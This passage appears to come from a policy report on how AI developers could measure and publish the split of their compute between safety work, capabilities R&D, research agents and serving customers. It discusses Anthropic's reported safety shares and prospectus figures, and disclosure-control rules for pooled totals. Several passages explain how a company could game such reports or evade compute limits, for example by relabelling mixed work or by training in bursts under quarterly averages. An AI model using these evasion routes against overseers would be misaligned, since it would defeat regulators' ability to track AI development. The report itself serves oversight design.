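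Partners can also do R&D. AI Futures Project warns that a developer could have another company generate synthetic data or perform rollouts and then send back the results. Lifland similarly suggests that a developer could use other companies' publicly available models for its own AI research. In both cases, the other company's records would show the work as ordinary service to a customer. A definition based on who runs the chips would exclude this work, so the developer would also have to report the AI work it buys.

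Idle chips can be classified by use or by purpose. If a developer reserves a cluster from 1 March for a training run that starts on 15 March, the chips do nothing for two weeks but are unavailable for anything else. They could count as idle because they are not running anything, or as capabilities R&D because they are reserved for it. Dean and Larsen classify by use, which is easier to measure. But a competitor could take a sudden rise in idle capacity as a sign that a large run was about to begin, although a delivery of new racks would look the same. Merging idle capacity with another category would hide the rise, but it would also make idle capacity harder to scrutinise, and that is an obvious place for a company to put work it did not want to report.

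### Rules for mixed work

Many of these cases involve work that improves both safety and capabilities. AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two. A company could count all mixed work as capabilities, split each project between the categories, or classify each project by its main purpose.

A hypothetical developer has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which provide roughly 100 million GPU-hours in a fortnight. It uses 20 million to serve customers, 4 million for misuse classifiers and 50 million for R&D unrelated to safety, and 6 million are idle. The remaining 20 million go to four kinds of work that a company might describe as safety. The table shows how many million GPU-hours of each kind would count as safety under each rule.

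| Work | Total | All mixed work is capabilities | Split | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research with no known use in training | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Interpretability research that also improves training | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Evaluations whose answers become training data | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Training models to follow instructions | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Safety total** | **20** | **4** | **11** | **12** |
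| Safety as a share of all compute | | 4% | 11% | 12% |
| Safety as a share of R&D | | 5.7% | 15.7% | 17.1% |
| Capabilities R&D as a share of all compute | | 66% | 59% | 58% |

The safety share triples between the strictest rule and the most generous one, while the capabilities share changes by only eight percentage points. An overseer that mainly wants to know how much compute goes into making models more capable can therefore tolerate some disagreement about the rule, but anyone using the safety share to compare companies needs them all to use the same rule.

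Counting all mixed work as capabilities is the hardest rule to exploit, because a company gains nothing by finding a safety benefit in its ordinary research. The rule also understates useful safety work. If a law limited capabilities R&D, the company would have a reason to drop interpretability research that helped its training team, or to stop the interpretability and training teams from talking to each other.

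The fractions are guesses, although they make the split look more accurate. In the example, managers judged that two thirds of the interpretability work, 60% of the evaluations and a quarter of the instruction training were for safety. Another company could choose quite different fractions for identical projects, and nothing in the log would prove either wrong.

An hour of research can serve both goals, but splitting also assumes that time spent on one is lost to the other. To model the effects of its proposals, AI Futures Project assumes that if a company used 25% of its compute for safety research, the side benefits to capabilities would equal the benefits of spending another 5% on capabilities directly. At that rate, the 12 million GPU-hours under the main-purpose rule would contribute as much to capabilities as 2.4 million hours of dedicated work, and all 12 million would still count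 as safety research. The rate is an assumption and could be far off, but adding an estimate of the side benefits makes more sense than leaving part of the safety research out of the safety total.

Classifying by main purpose is simple and probably close to how companies already plan their budgets, but a company can change a project's stated purpose without changing anything else. The developer in the example might argue that teaching models to follow instructions is mainly safety work, because an obedient model is less likely to do something its users do not want. The developer's safety share would then rise from 12% to 20%.

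A company could avoid much of this by reporting mixed work on its own line. The example would then show 4% for safety, 16% for mixed work and 50% for capabilities, and readers could apply whichever rule they preferred. This seems the best choice for a public report. Readers could infer little about the next training run from the extra line, as long as it did not include a large part of that run's post-training.

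AI Futures Project suggests a more radical alternative: requiring companies to use a minimum share of compute for safety research and to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. An auditor would then only have to check that the company had published the work, not decide whether it was really about safety. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the whole cost but share the benefits with its competitors. However, researchers might avoid testing their ideas on the company's most advanced models and code because they could not publish the details, which might make the research less useful. AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a share of about 5% and raising it to perhaps 25% if the system works.

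### Accounting rules that limit gaming

Much of the earlier work on compute accounting concerns single models, because some laws apply only to models developed with more than a certain amount of compute. Casper and colleagues (2025) proposed seven principles for this kind of accounting. They argue for counting development broadly, and criticise guidelines that would count only end-to-end training and leave out recomputation (repeating some calculations to save memory) and discarded branches (versions of the model that the developer abandons). If developers could leave these out, they could keep large parts of their work away from regulators.

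This problem is easier to solve for a whole company. An abandoned run used chips, so its GPU-hours are in the company's total whether or not it contributed to a released model. The main ways for a company to under-report capabilities R&D are therefore to label the work as another category or to leave chips out of the total.

Casper and colleagues would exclude the compute behind existing open resources, such as a model that anyone can download. The same exception makes sense for a company's allocation, since the company did not use that compute. The exception should not cover data the company commissioned from a contractor. Casper and colleagues also allow several legal entities in a formal partnership to count as one developer, which would help stop a company from moving its research to a partner.

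Their principles allow reasonable estimates but require itemised reports. Some estimation is unavoidable in a company-wide report, for instance when a customer's transcripts are missing. Itemising is more of a problem, because an itemised report for a whole company would amount to something like the full log, including the dates and size of each training run. Only an auditor or a public authority could safely receive it. For the public, Dean and Larsen suggest describing perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. With 30 independent draws, a project with 10% of the non-capabilities compute would have a 96% chance of appearing at least once, and a project with 1% would have a 26% chance. This would expose a large mislabelled project fairly reliably if the descriptions were honest.

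Another principle is to set separate thresholds for cost and compute. A company's allocation has no such threshold, but there is still good reason to keep the two measures separate. Anthropic's share offering documents give the cost of serving customers as a percentage of compute costs. If the company serves customers on cheaper chips than it uses for research, the percentage will be higher when compute is measured in H100-equivalents.

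Casper and colleagues also want regulators to update thresholds and standards regularly, and recent changes in how developers train models support this. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now also use a lot of compute for synthetic data, post-training for reasoning, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and regulators often do not count this compute. The EU has since widened its definition, and developers must now include synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as pre-training in their estimates of training compute, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A company would need to revise its categories in a similar way and recalculate some old figures each time to keep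 its reports comparable.

Carbon accounting has a rule for what a company may leave out. *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint* (2026) explains that, under an international standard for measuring environmental impact, organisations must justify any exclusion and show that it falls below a threshold, typically 1% of energy or mass. Requiring developers to justify exclusions would work well for compute, but a 1% threshold is too high for the largest developers. One per cent of the fleet that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is about 17,400 H100-equivalents. In 90 days, at a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, those chips could perform about 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the upper end of Epoch AI's estimated range for training GPT-4o. The threshold should therefore be a fixed amount of compute, small enough that developers could not leave out a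 significant training run.

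## Shares, ratios and indexed growth

Once a developer has sorted its compute into categories, it can publish normalised figures that show the breakdown without giving any amounts. In a hypothetical example, a developer's fleet grows from 500,000 to 1,000,000 H100-equivalents in a year. Capabilities R&D grows from 320,000 to 400,000, including internal inference, which grows from 20,000 to 120,000. External inference grows from 100,000 to 400,000. Capabilities R&D compute costs $3 billion in the first year and $3.75 billion in the second, while salaries and other R&D costs stay at $2 billion.

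| Figure | Formula | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of total compute | Compute for capabilities R&D ÷ total compute | 64% | 40% |
| Ratio of two uses | Internal inference ÷ external inference | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Indexed growth | 100 × compute for capabilities R&D now ÷ the same in the base year | 100 | 125 |
| Capital share | R&D compute spending ÷ total R&D spending | 60% | 65% |

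All four figures are accurate, so a developer could choose the impression it gave by publishing only one of them. The company used 25% more compute for capabilities R&D than the year before, and its internal models used six times as much, but someone who saw only the share would probably conclude that the company was turning away from this work.

### Share of total compute

A share shows how a company divides what it has. It allows readers to compare companies of very different sizes, and to see whether management has moved chips from customers to research. But readers cannot tell how much compute each use gets, because that also depends on the total:

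Compute for a use = share × total compute

If total compute triples and the capabilities share stays at 64%, compute for capabilities R&D also triples, but the published share doesn't change. If the share falls from 64% to 40% while the total doubles, as in the example, compute for capabilities R&D rises by 25%, which can't be seen from the share alone.

An activity uses less compute than before only if its share falls by a larger factor than the fleet grows. If the fleet doubles, the share for capabilities R&D must fall from 64% to below 32% before it uses less compute. A developer whose fleet grew seventeenfold, as OpenAI's did over two years, could cut the share from 64% to 4% and still use slightly more compute for capabilities R&D than before.

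The same arithmetic applies to Dean and Larsen's plan for slowing AI development, in which a fictional company cuts capabilities R&D from 64% to 19% of its compute. If the company's compute fleet then quadrupled every year, it would be using as much compute for capabilities R&D as before the cut after about ten months, with the share still at 19%.

Rules written as shares have this weakness too. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic discussed reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents. A share reserved for safety grows with the company's compute, which is presumably what a regulator would want, but so does the amount agents may use. If agents may use at most 20% of R&D compute, tripling R&D compute triples their allowance. An overseer that wants to hold back AI R&D automation therefore needs to limit the amount of compute agents use or how fast that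 amount grows.

A share can also change because another category changes. Suppose the hypothetical developer receives 100,000 new chips in the first year but has not yet switched them on. Its capabilities share drops from 64% to 53%, although every researcher has the same compute as before. Publishing shares of the compute in use would avoid this problem but would leave out idle chips.

### The ratio of internal to external inference

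The ratio of internal to external inference helps to separate automation from company growth, and other kinds of work affect it less than they affect the internal share. Suppose internal inference takes 10% of a fleet and external inference 40%, and a new training run then takes a fifth of the chips from each. The shares fall to 8% and 32%, but the ratio stays at 0.25. Someone following only the internal share might think that the company's agents were doing less.

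For the same reason, a competitor learns little about training runs from the ratio. The ratio will rise if a developer takes the chips for a run mainly from those serving customers, but also if agents do more work or the company's models need less compute to serve.

More efficient serving can change the ratio substantially. Anthropic has claimed that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Tom's Hardware reports that the company attributed this to both lower prices and better efficiency. If efficiency accounted for the full 40% and all customers switched to the new model, the ratio would rise by two thirds. If the company's own agents switched too, their compute would also fall, and the ratio might hardly change.

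The ratio of agent compute to customer compute doesn't show how large either amount is. A small developer with 1,000 chips for agents and 4,000 for customers has the same ratio as one with 100,000 and 400,000. The ratio also becomes useless when a company has few customers, and a laboratory that sells nothing has no finite ratio, however few chips its agents use.

Several ratios can reveal a full breakdown. Suppose a developer divides its compute into external inference and three other categories, and reports that the three are 0.25, 2 and 0.75 times the size of external inference. The total is then 4 times external inference, so external inference takes 25% of the compute and the others take 6.25%, 50% and 18.75%. A developer that publishes ratios because it considers shares too sensitive should therefore publish only one or two.

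### Growth from a base period

An index sets the amount in a base period to 100 and gives later amounts relative to it. It corrects the main weakness of a share, because readers can see growth without learning how large the fleet is. A developer does not need a separate index for every category. If it publishes its shares and an index of total compute, readers can calculate the rest:

Index for a use = index of total compute × share now ÷ share in the base period

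If total compute triples and the share stays at 64%, the index for capabilities R&D is 300 × 64 ÷ 64, or 300. If the total doubles and the share falls to 40%, the index is 200 × 40 ÷ 64, or 125. Publishing the index therefore discloses the tripling and the 25% increase, which the shares alone don't show.

The developer still has to name the unit, because OpenAI's index, for example, would have risen much faster in H100-equivalents than in electrical power.

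Growth can also look dramatic when the starting amount is small. If agents used 1,000 H100-equivalents in the base quarter and 20,000 two years later, their index is 2,000, but they account for only 2% of a fleet of a million. A developer could also make later growth look modest by choosing an unusually busy base quarter. This works only if it publishes a single growth figure, because anyone with the full series can recalculate from another base quarter.

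An index has a more serious weakness as a way to protect secrets. If a reader learns the true amount for any one period, the rest follow:

Amount in any period = known amount × index in that period ÷ index in the period of the known amount

Suppose a developer publishes an index of total compute for six quarters, with values of 100, 120, 150, 190, 240 and 300. A former employee then mentions that the fleet had 950,000 H100-equivalents in the fourth quarter. Each index point therefore represents 5,000 H100-equivalents, so the fleet grew from 500,000 to 1.5 million over the six quarters. If the developer also publishes shares, a reader can work out the amount of compute in every category for every quarter, including those covered by future reports.

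An estimate can replace a leaked figure. If the reader's estimate for the fourth quarter is 20% too high, every other amount will also be 20% too high, but the growth rates will be correct. The reader can also combine estimates from different quarters by using the index to convert each one to the same quarter and then averaging them. An index therefore makes outside estimates of a fleet more accurate over time.

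Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at around 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of about 12 to 17 million. If a smaller developer announced that it had 2% of the world's AI compute, anyone could use that total to convert the share to roughly 230,000 to 350,000 H100-equivalents.

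A developer that suspected a leak could start a new index and publish nothing linking it to the old one. The leaked amount would then give readers only a rough starting point for the new series. But the public could not see any growth between the last period of the old index and the first period of the new one, so a developer could time the break to hide a sudden expansion. An auditor who knew the linking figure could at least report whether anything unusual had happened.

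An index of total compute adds little disclosure risk for the largest developers, because outsiders can already estimate the size of their fleets. An index of pre-training compute is much riskier, since it would show when a run started and how much larger it was than the last one.

### Compute's share of R&D spending

The capital share is Metric 13 in Chan and colleagues' list. R&D spending other than compute is mostly salaries, with the rest going to data and other costs. If AI agents take over work a company would otherwise have hired people to do, it will spend more on compute relative to staff. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that a rising capital share could indicate increasing automation. They treat both the capital share and the distribution of compute as evidence of how far companies have automated research, but not of how fast AI is improving or how well people oversee the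 work.

The capital share doesn't show what the compute is used for. In the example at the start of this section, the developer spends $3 billion on R&D compute and $2 billion on everything else, so its capital share is 60%. The share would rise to 75% if the developer spent another $3 billion on a pre-training run, or if it cut $0.5 billion from salaries and spent $1.5 billion more on research agents. Only the second case is automation. Headcount (Metric 11) would help to distinguish the two, since the number of researchers would probably fall only in the second.

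Changes in wages and chip prices can also make the capital share misleading. Leading AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, and if the developer in the example had to double its pay and other R&D costs to $4 billion, its capital share would fall to 43% even if its agents were doing more than ever. If the price of compute halved, the developer could buy twice as much for the same $3 billion, and its capital share would stay at 60%. The share would not show that doubling, which is a serious gap for an overseer worried about rapid growth in compute.

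Most companies' accounts do not contain the exact figures needed to calculate the capital share. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), which describes a draft of the company's share prospectus, reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses. This ratio, 58%, is not the capital share, because the compute figure includes serving customers and the operating expenses include sales and marketing.

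The choice of measure can reverse the trend. Anthropic's revenue and operating losses imply operating expenses of about $3.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and $17 billion in the first half of 2026. Compute and infrastructure fell from 71% of these expenses to 53%, even though spending on them nearly quadrupled. One reason is that sales and marketing costs, which have nothing to do with how the company does research, grew sixteenfold.

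Reported figures for Anthropic give a rough minimum for the true capital share. According to Tom's Hardware, the company kept 66% of its $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying for partner fees, marketing and the costs of serving customers. It had an operating loss of $0.7 billion, so its remaining expenses, mainly R&D and administration, came to about $11.4 billion. At least $5.9 billion of compute went to training, research and internal use. The capital share was therefore at least about 52%, and higher if administration was a large part of the $11.4 billion. The estimate assumes that staff outside R&D used little of the internal compute.

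### Anthropic's safety share

Anthropic published shares of its own R&D compute in September 2026. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters) that, in a sample week in July, safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% within the research that AI itself carried out. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives the same shares for the week of 13 to 20 July and lists alignment research, interpretability and evaluations as examples of safety work.

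Anthropic counted work as capabilities if it advanced safety and capabilities equally, and therefore called its figures conservative. The rule could be slightly stricter, because a project that Anthropic judged to be 70% about safety could presumably still count as safety work.

The company also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a very large model. A 6% share of compute could therefore correspond to a much larger share of researchers or projects. Anthropic describes the figures as a snapshot and expects them to shift if developers agree to slow down. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measurements from inside the company and, according to Soni, will publish them regularly.

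Regular publication would help a great deal, because a single week is weak evidence of what is normal. Suppose R&D uses 100 units of compute, including 30 for a large training run and 6 for safety. If the company stops the run and leaves those chips idle, safety's share rises from 6% to 8.6% without any extra safety work. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. A similar delay during the sample week could have made the safety share unusually high.

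The two shares have different denominators, and some press coverage confused them. EconoTimes took the 12% to be AI-driven research's share of all AI R&D compute. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that 6% to 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

| Account | What the 6% describes | What the 12% describes |
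|---|---|---|
| Soni, Infobae | Safety work as a share of AI R&D compute | Safety work as a share of the compute for AI-led R&D |
| EconoTimes | Safety work as a share of AI R&D compute | AI-driven R&D as a share of AI R&D compute |
| Ghaffary | Low end of safety monitoring's share of computing resources | High end of the same share |

Soni and Infobae agree on both denominators, so the EconoTimes version of the 12% is almost certainly a mistake. People following AI R&D automation could find it easy to accept, because an overseer would want to know the share of research compute that AI agents use. Anyone who took 12% as the starting point would misjudge all later growth. Bloomberg's version makes Anthropic's safety work look larger than it was. R&D accounted for roughly two thirds to three quarters of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so 6% of R&D compute is about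 4% of the total.

The correct shares do put an upper limit on the number EconoTimes thought it had found, which was AI-led research's share of R&D compute. Suppose Anthropic's R&D used 100 units of compute that week, 6 of them for safety. If AI-led research had used 60 units, the 12% of it that went to safety would be 7.2 units, more than the 6 used for all safety work. AI-led research therefore used at most about 50 units, or about 57 allowing for rounding. A better estimate would require the safety share of the remaining research. If that was 5%, AI-led research used about 14% of R&D compute, and if it was 2%, about 40%.

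The higher safety share in AI-led research may mean that Anthropic directs its agents towards safety work, but it could also result from who leads the largest training runs. People probably still lead most of these runs, which would add a great deal of capabilities compute to the human-led total. AI-led research could then have a higher safety share even if agents and human researchers divided their projects between safety and capabilities in the same way.

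### Compute in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October 2026, five weeks after it published the safety shares. The company has to tell investors what compute costs, so the filing includes a total, which the earlier measurements lacked. Tom's Hardware reported the amounts for the first half of the year and calculated what was left after serving customers.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
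|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8 times |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3 times |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4 times |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9 times |

The cost of serving customers more than doubled in a year, but its share of compute costs fell. All other compute costs rose from about 52% to 66% of the total, and from 1.2 to 2.5 times the cost of serving customers. The filing puts research agents and larger training runs under a single R&D heading, so an overseer can't tell from it which of them caused this increase.

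By contrast, The Indian Express reports that compute and infrastructure costs fell from 201% of revenue to 55%. Compute spending still nearly quadrupled over that period. The lower ratio is good news for investors, but someone interested in the pace of AI development could easily mistake it for a slowdown in compute spending.

Constant shares could also hide very large future increases in spending. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, compared with about $18 billion a year at the early 2026 rate. If training, research and internal use still took 66%, annual spending on them would rise from about $12 billion to $68 billion. Even if their share fell to 12%, Anthropic would spend about as much on them as it did in early 2026. Anthropic can cancel some of the deals, so the actual amount could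 be considerably lower.

Besides the chip percentages and power figures mentioned earlier, the October filing omitted how Anthropic decides the split of compute between training, research and serving. Anthropic described compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". The filing also left blank the company's total purchase commitments, a table of its contractual obligations, its third-quarter revenue and its run-rate revenue. Companies normally fill in such blanks in an amended filing before they set a share price, so these are not redactions in the usual sense. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), apparently based on a later version, gives $900.9 billion for long-term purchase commitments and leases, and $33 billion for revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

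thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* pointed out that readers could work out the missing revenue figure for the third quarter of 2026 from other numbers. Anthropic reported revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee over the 12 months to the end of September, and had about 5,300 employees, which gives total revenue of about $35 billion. Subtracting the $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 leaves $18.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and the last quarter of 2025 together. The 2025 quarter must have brought in between about $1.7 billion and $2.7 billion, because the company's revenue was rising and the year's total was $4.6 billion. That leaves $16 billion to $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, consistent with the $16.8 billion that Bloomberg reported.

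The same method works for compute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) gives second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion and reports that compute and infrastructure costs rose 300% from a year earlier. Tom's Hardware gives revenue per dollar of compute in that quarter as $2.08. Dividing $11.6 billion by 2.08 gives compute costs of about $5.6 billion. A 300% rise is a quadrupling, so costs in the second quarter of 2025 were about $1.4 billion. Subtracting these second-quarter costs from the half-year totals gives first-quarter costs of $0.9 billion in 2025 and $3.4 billion in 2026.

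The result implies revenue of $0.39 per dollar of compute in the first quarter of 2025, close to the reported figure of $0.40, which the calculation did not use. One ratio, one growth rate and a few totals are therefore enough to reconstruct four quarters of compute spending. The reconstruction also shows that spending rose by about two thirds between the first and second quarters of 2026, which is hard to see in the half-year figures.

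### From a share to an amount

The prospectus and the September measurement together suggest that Anthropic spent roughly $356 million on safety compute in the first half of 2026, which is 6 per cent of $5.93 billion. If free access to Claude cost nothing, the remainder would be $6.57 billion and the safety share $394 million. The two estimates work out to about $14 million to $15 million a week. At the higher spending of the second quarter, which is closer to the July sample, the range would be about $17 million to $19 million a week.

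This calculation depends on several assumptions.

| Assumption | Why it may be wrong | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The July week was typical | A large training run may have started or stopped | Unknown |
| Safety's share of compute equals its share of the cost | Safety work may use cheaper or more expensive chips, and short-term capacity costs more | Unknown |
| "AI R&D" covers the same work in both documents | The remainder includes internal use of Claude, some of it perhaps outside research | Estimate too high |
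| All the spending pays for compute in use | It includes other infrastructure, and Anthropic records costs when capacity becomes available, even if chips are idle | Estimate too high |
| Serving customers cost only compute | That cost may include other expenses, which would leave more compute for R&D | Estimate too low |
| Work that benefits safety and capabilities equally is not safety work | Some of it makes models safer | Estimate too low |
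| The share is exactly 6% | It could be anything from 5.5% to 6.5% | $326 million to $427 million |

The errors in these assumptions could partly cancel out, but nobody outside Anthropic can check whether they do. The result is good enough to establish that safety compute cost hundreds of millions of dollars in six months, rather than tens of millions or billions, but too rough to detect a change of 10% or 20%.

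Safety compute can also be estimated from the number of chips a developer has. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's fleet at 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If 66% of it did R&D and 6% of that was for safety, safety work used about 47,000 H100-equivalents, or between 33,000 and 68,000 across Epoch AI's 90% interval. The fleet was probably larger by July. In a week, 47,000 H100-equivalents provide 7.9 million GPU-hours, slightly less than a 10^25 FLOP training run needs at 30% utilisation.

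A competitor could do very little with these numbers, since knowing what Anthropic spends on safety does not help anyone build a better model. But the calculation would be just as easy for a more sensitive category, such as pre-training.

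## Summaries over time and across companies

A developer can make this kind of calculation harder by merging categories of work, reporting less often or later, or letting a third party combine its figures with those of other companies. Each of these also deprives the overseer of information, though not always the information a competitor would want.

### Merging categories

Suppose a developer starts a large pre-training run and takes the chips for it from experiments and post-training.

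| Category | Before the run | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2% | 35% |
| Experiments and data generation | 45% | 17% |
| Post-training | 13% | 8% |
| Research agents | 4% | 4% |
| Everything else | 36% | 36% |

If the developer merges pre-training with post-training, the total jumps from 15% to 43%, and anyone can see that a run has begun. The total only rises from 47% to 52% if it merges pre-training with experiments, and stays at 60% if it merges all three. Which categories the developer merges therefore matters more than how many. To hide a run, it has to merge pre-training with a large category that shrinks when the run begins.

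Merging rows protects very little information if one kind of work accounts for most of the total. A few years ago, when pre-training made up nearly all training compute, a total for "training" would have been almost the same as the pre-training figure.

Research agents have their own row in this example, so an overseer would notice if their share rose from 4% to 12%. The overseer could no longer see large training runs, but it could still track AI R&D automation.

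Leaving out a row doesn't hide its value, because the shares add up to 100% and readers can subtract the others. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a guide for national statistical offices, gives an example in which an office withholds one of three figures for industrial production. The total is 56,600 and the other two figures are 47,600 and 8,002, so the missing one must be 998, and the office has to withhold a second figure to protect it.

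Developers also need to keep the same categories from one report to the next. The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), which advises British government statisticians, warns about overlapping tables. If one table covers people aged 15 to 19 and another covers those aged 15 to 18, the difference gives the figure for 19-year-olds. Similarly, a developer that reported the combined compute for pre-training and experiments to investors, and the compute for experiments alone in a blog post, would reveal how much it used for pre-training.

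### Longer and later reports

The earlier example described a pre-training run that used 35% of a developer's 500,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. Suppose this run lasts from 1 February to 1 May, and the share of the company's compute used by research agents rises from 5% to 20% on 1 March. The table compares three reporting schedules, all starting on 1 January, with separate rows for pre-training and research agents.

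| Report | Publication | First sign of the agents' growth | What a rival learns about the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortnightly | One week after the period | 18 March, as 16.8% | Its existence by 18 February and its exact start date by 4 March |
| Quarterly | 30 days after the period | 30 April, as 10.2% | Its existence on 30 April and its size on 30 July, but no exact dates |
| Annual | Six months after the period | 30 June of the next year, as 17.6% | Its size, 14 months after it ended, but no dates |

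The exact start date can be calculated from the fortnightly reports because the run began partway through a period. Pre-training's share is 27.5% in that fortnight and 35% in the next. Since 27.5% is eleven fourteenths of 35%, the run occupied the last 11 days of the first fortnight if it started at full size. A gradual start would make the date uncertain by only a few days.

A longer period hides the dates of the run but not its size. Pre-training's share in the annual report is 8.6%, which over 365 days equals the whole fleet working for 31.5 days, the same as 35% of it working for 90 days. A rival that can estimate the fleet's capacity can therefore calculate the same 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP as before. To hide the run's size, a developer has to report pre-training together with other work, or delay the report until the size no longer matters.

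The quarterly report is late and misleading for the overseer. The agents' share has quadrupled, but the first report after the change shows it only doubling, because it averages two months at the old level with one at the new. The full 20% doesn't appear until 30 July, five months after the change. The annual report appears 16 months after the change, when the overseer can do little except study what happened.

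Long averaging periods also make limits on compute easier to evade. The simplest option that AI Futures Project proposes is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, which a government might enforce by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference. If a government adopted a milder rule that at least 80% of compute must go to serving customers, and checked it against a quarterly average, a company could train a model on its entire fleet for 18 days and serve customers for the rest of the quarter. With 500,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, those 18 days would allow about 3 × 10^26 FLOP of training, six times the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o. A fortnightly average would limit the company to less than three days of such training at a time.

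Fortnightly figures fluctuate for reasons that don't matter to overseers. A failed job or a delivery of new racks can change the shares for a week or two. An overseer would need to ask the developer about many of these changes, and most would turn out to be unimportant. But if AI research is speeding up, these false alarms are a much smaller problem than a five-month delay.

### Pooling several companies

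Governments could also collect figures from every large developer and publish only the total, as Chan and colleagues suggest. The larger a company is, the more clearly a jump in its figures would show up in that total.

Suppose five companies have 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 units of compute, and each uses 10% of it for research agents. The pooled share is also 10%. If the largest company raises its share to 30%, the pooled share rises to 18%. If the smallest instead raises its share to 60%, the pooled share rises to only 12.5%, which modest growth at all five could also produce. The smallest company may have automated most of its research, but the pooled share would give the public no reason to suspect it.

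A simple average of the five shares, which ignores company size, would rise to 14% in the first case and 20% in the second. It is therefore better at revealing a change at a small company but worse for a large one. A median would be worse than either, because it would stay at 10% in both cases and, with an odd number of companies, always equals one company's true figure.

Business statistics usually cover many firms, so one firm's figure has little effect on the total. Epoch AI's list of the largest AI chip users has only five companies, and each could subtract its own figure from the total to get the combined figure for the other four. Adding small developers would do little to protect the large ones. Hundepool and colleagues describe a region with 51 mining companies, where one company accounts for 99% of the turnover. The region's total is a very good estimate of that company's turnover,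 even though it includes 50 other firms.

### The dominance and p% rules

Statistical offices use fixed rules to decide whether a total is safe to publish. Let X be the total, x₁ the largest contribution, x₂ the second largest, and so on. Under the dominance rule, a total is unsafe if the largest n contributors account for more than k% of it:

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ > (k ÷ 100) × X

The p% rule is about how accurately the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest. It subtracts its own figure from the total, and what remains is the most that the largest contributor could have. The estimate is too high by whatever the smaller contributors have. A total is unsafe if that error is less than p% of the true figure:

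X − x₁ − x₂ < (p ÷ 100) × x₁

Suppose three developers use 50, 46 and 4 units, for a total of 100. The second developer can subtract its own 46 from the total and learn that the largest uses at most 54. The true figure is 50, so the estimate is only 8% too high and the total fails a 10% rule. The formula gives the same result, because 100 − 50 − 46 = 4, which is less than 10% of 50.

If the five companies' figures are 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5, the second company can subtract its own 30 from the total of 100 and conclude only that the largest company's figure is at most 70. This is 75% too high, so the total passes easily. The table applies both rules to these examples and to Epoch AI's estimates of the five largest fleets at the end of 2025. The dominance limits are among the examples in the Government Analysis Function guidance.

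| Test | 50, 46, 4 | 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | Epoch AI's fleet estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest contributor has at most 60% | Pass (50%) | Pass (40%) | Pass (28%) |
| Largest two have at most 90% | Fail (96%) | Pass (70%) | Pass (54%) |
| Error is at least 10% of the largest | Fail (8%) | Pass (75%) | Pass (163%) |

The 60% limit doesn't prevent the problem with the three developers because it doesn't account for what the second-largest already knows. A limit on the combined share of the largest two does, but it can be too strict. If the companies use 52, 50 and 8 units, the largest two have 93% of the total and exceed the 90% limit. Yet the second company would estimate the largest's use at 60 units, which is 15% too high. Hundepool and colleagues therefore recommend the p% rule.

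British guidance says that p is typically between 5% and 25%, and that the exact value should stay secret. A company that knows p can use it to narrow down a rival's figure. Suppose three companies use 50, 45 and 5 units, which just passes a 10% rule. The second company subtracts its own 45 from the total of 100 and gets 55. If it also knows that the total passed a 10% rule, it can infer that 55 is at least 10% higher than the largest company's figure, so that figure is at most 50, which is its actual value.

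Statistical offices often set a minimum number of contributors as well. The usual minimum is three, because with only two, each can work out the other's figure exactly. In Britain, the Statistics of Trade Act 1947 bars reports from disclosing the number of returns if it is below five, and official guidance treats totals from fewer than five businesses as unsafe in many cases. The leading AI developers would barely meet a minimum of five, and would fall short if one refused to take part.

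The p% rule assumes that the second company knows nothing about the smaller ones except that their figures can't be negative. AI developers know more than that. A stricter version, the prior-posterior rule, allows for a contributor that can already estimate the smaller companies' combined total to within q%. A total is then unsafe if:

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p ÷ q) × x₁

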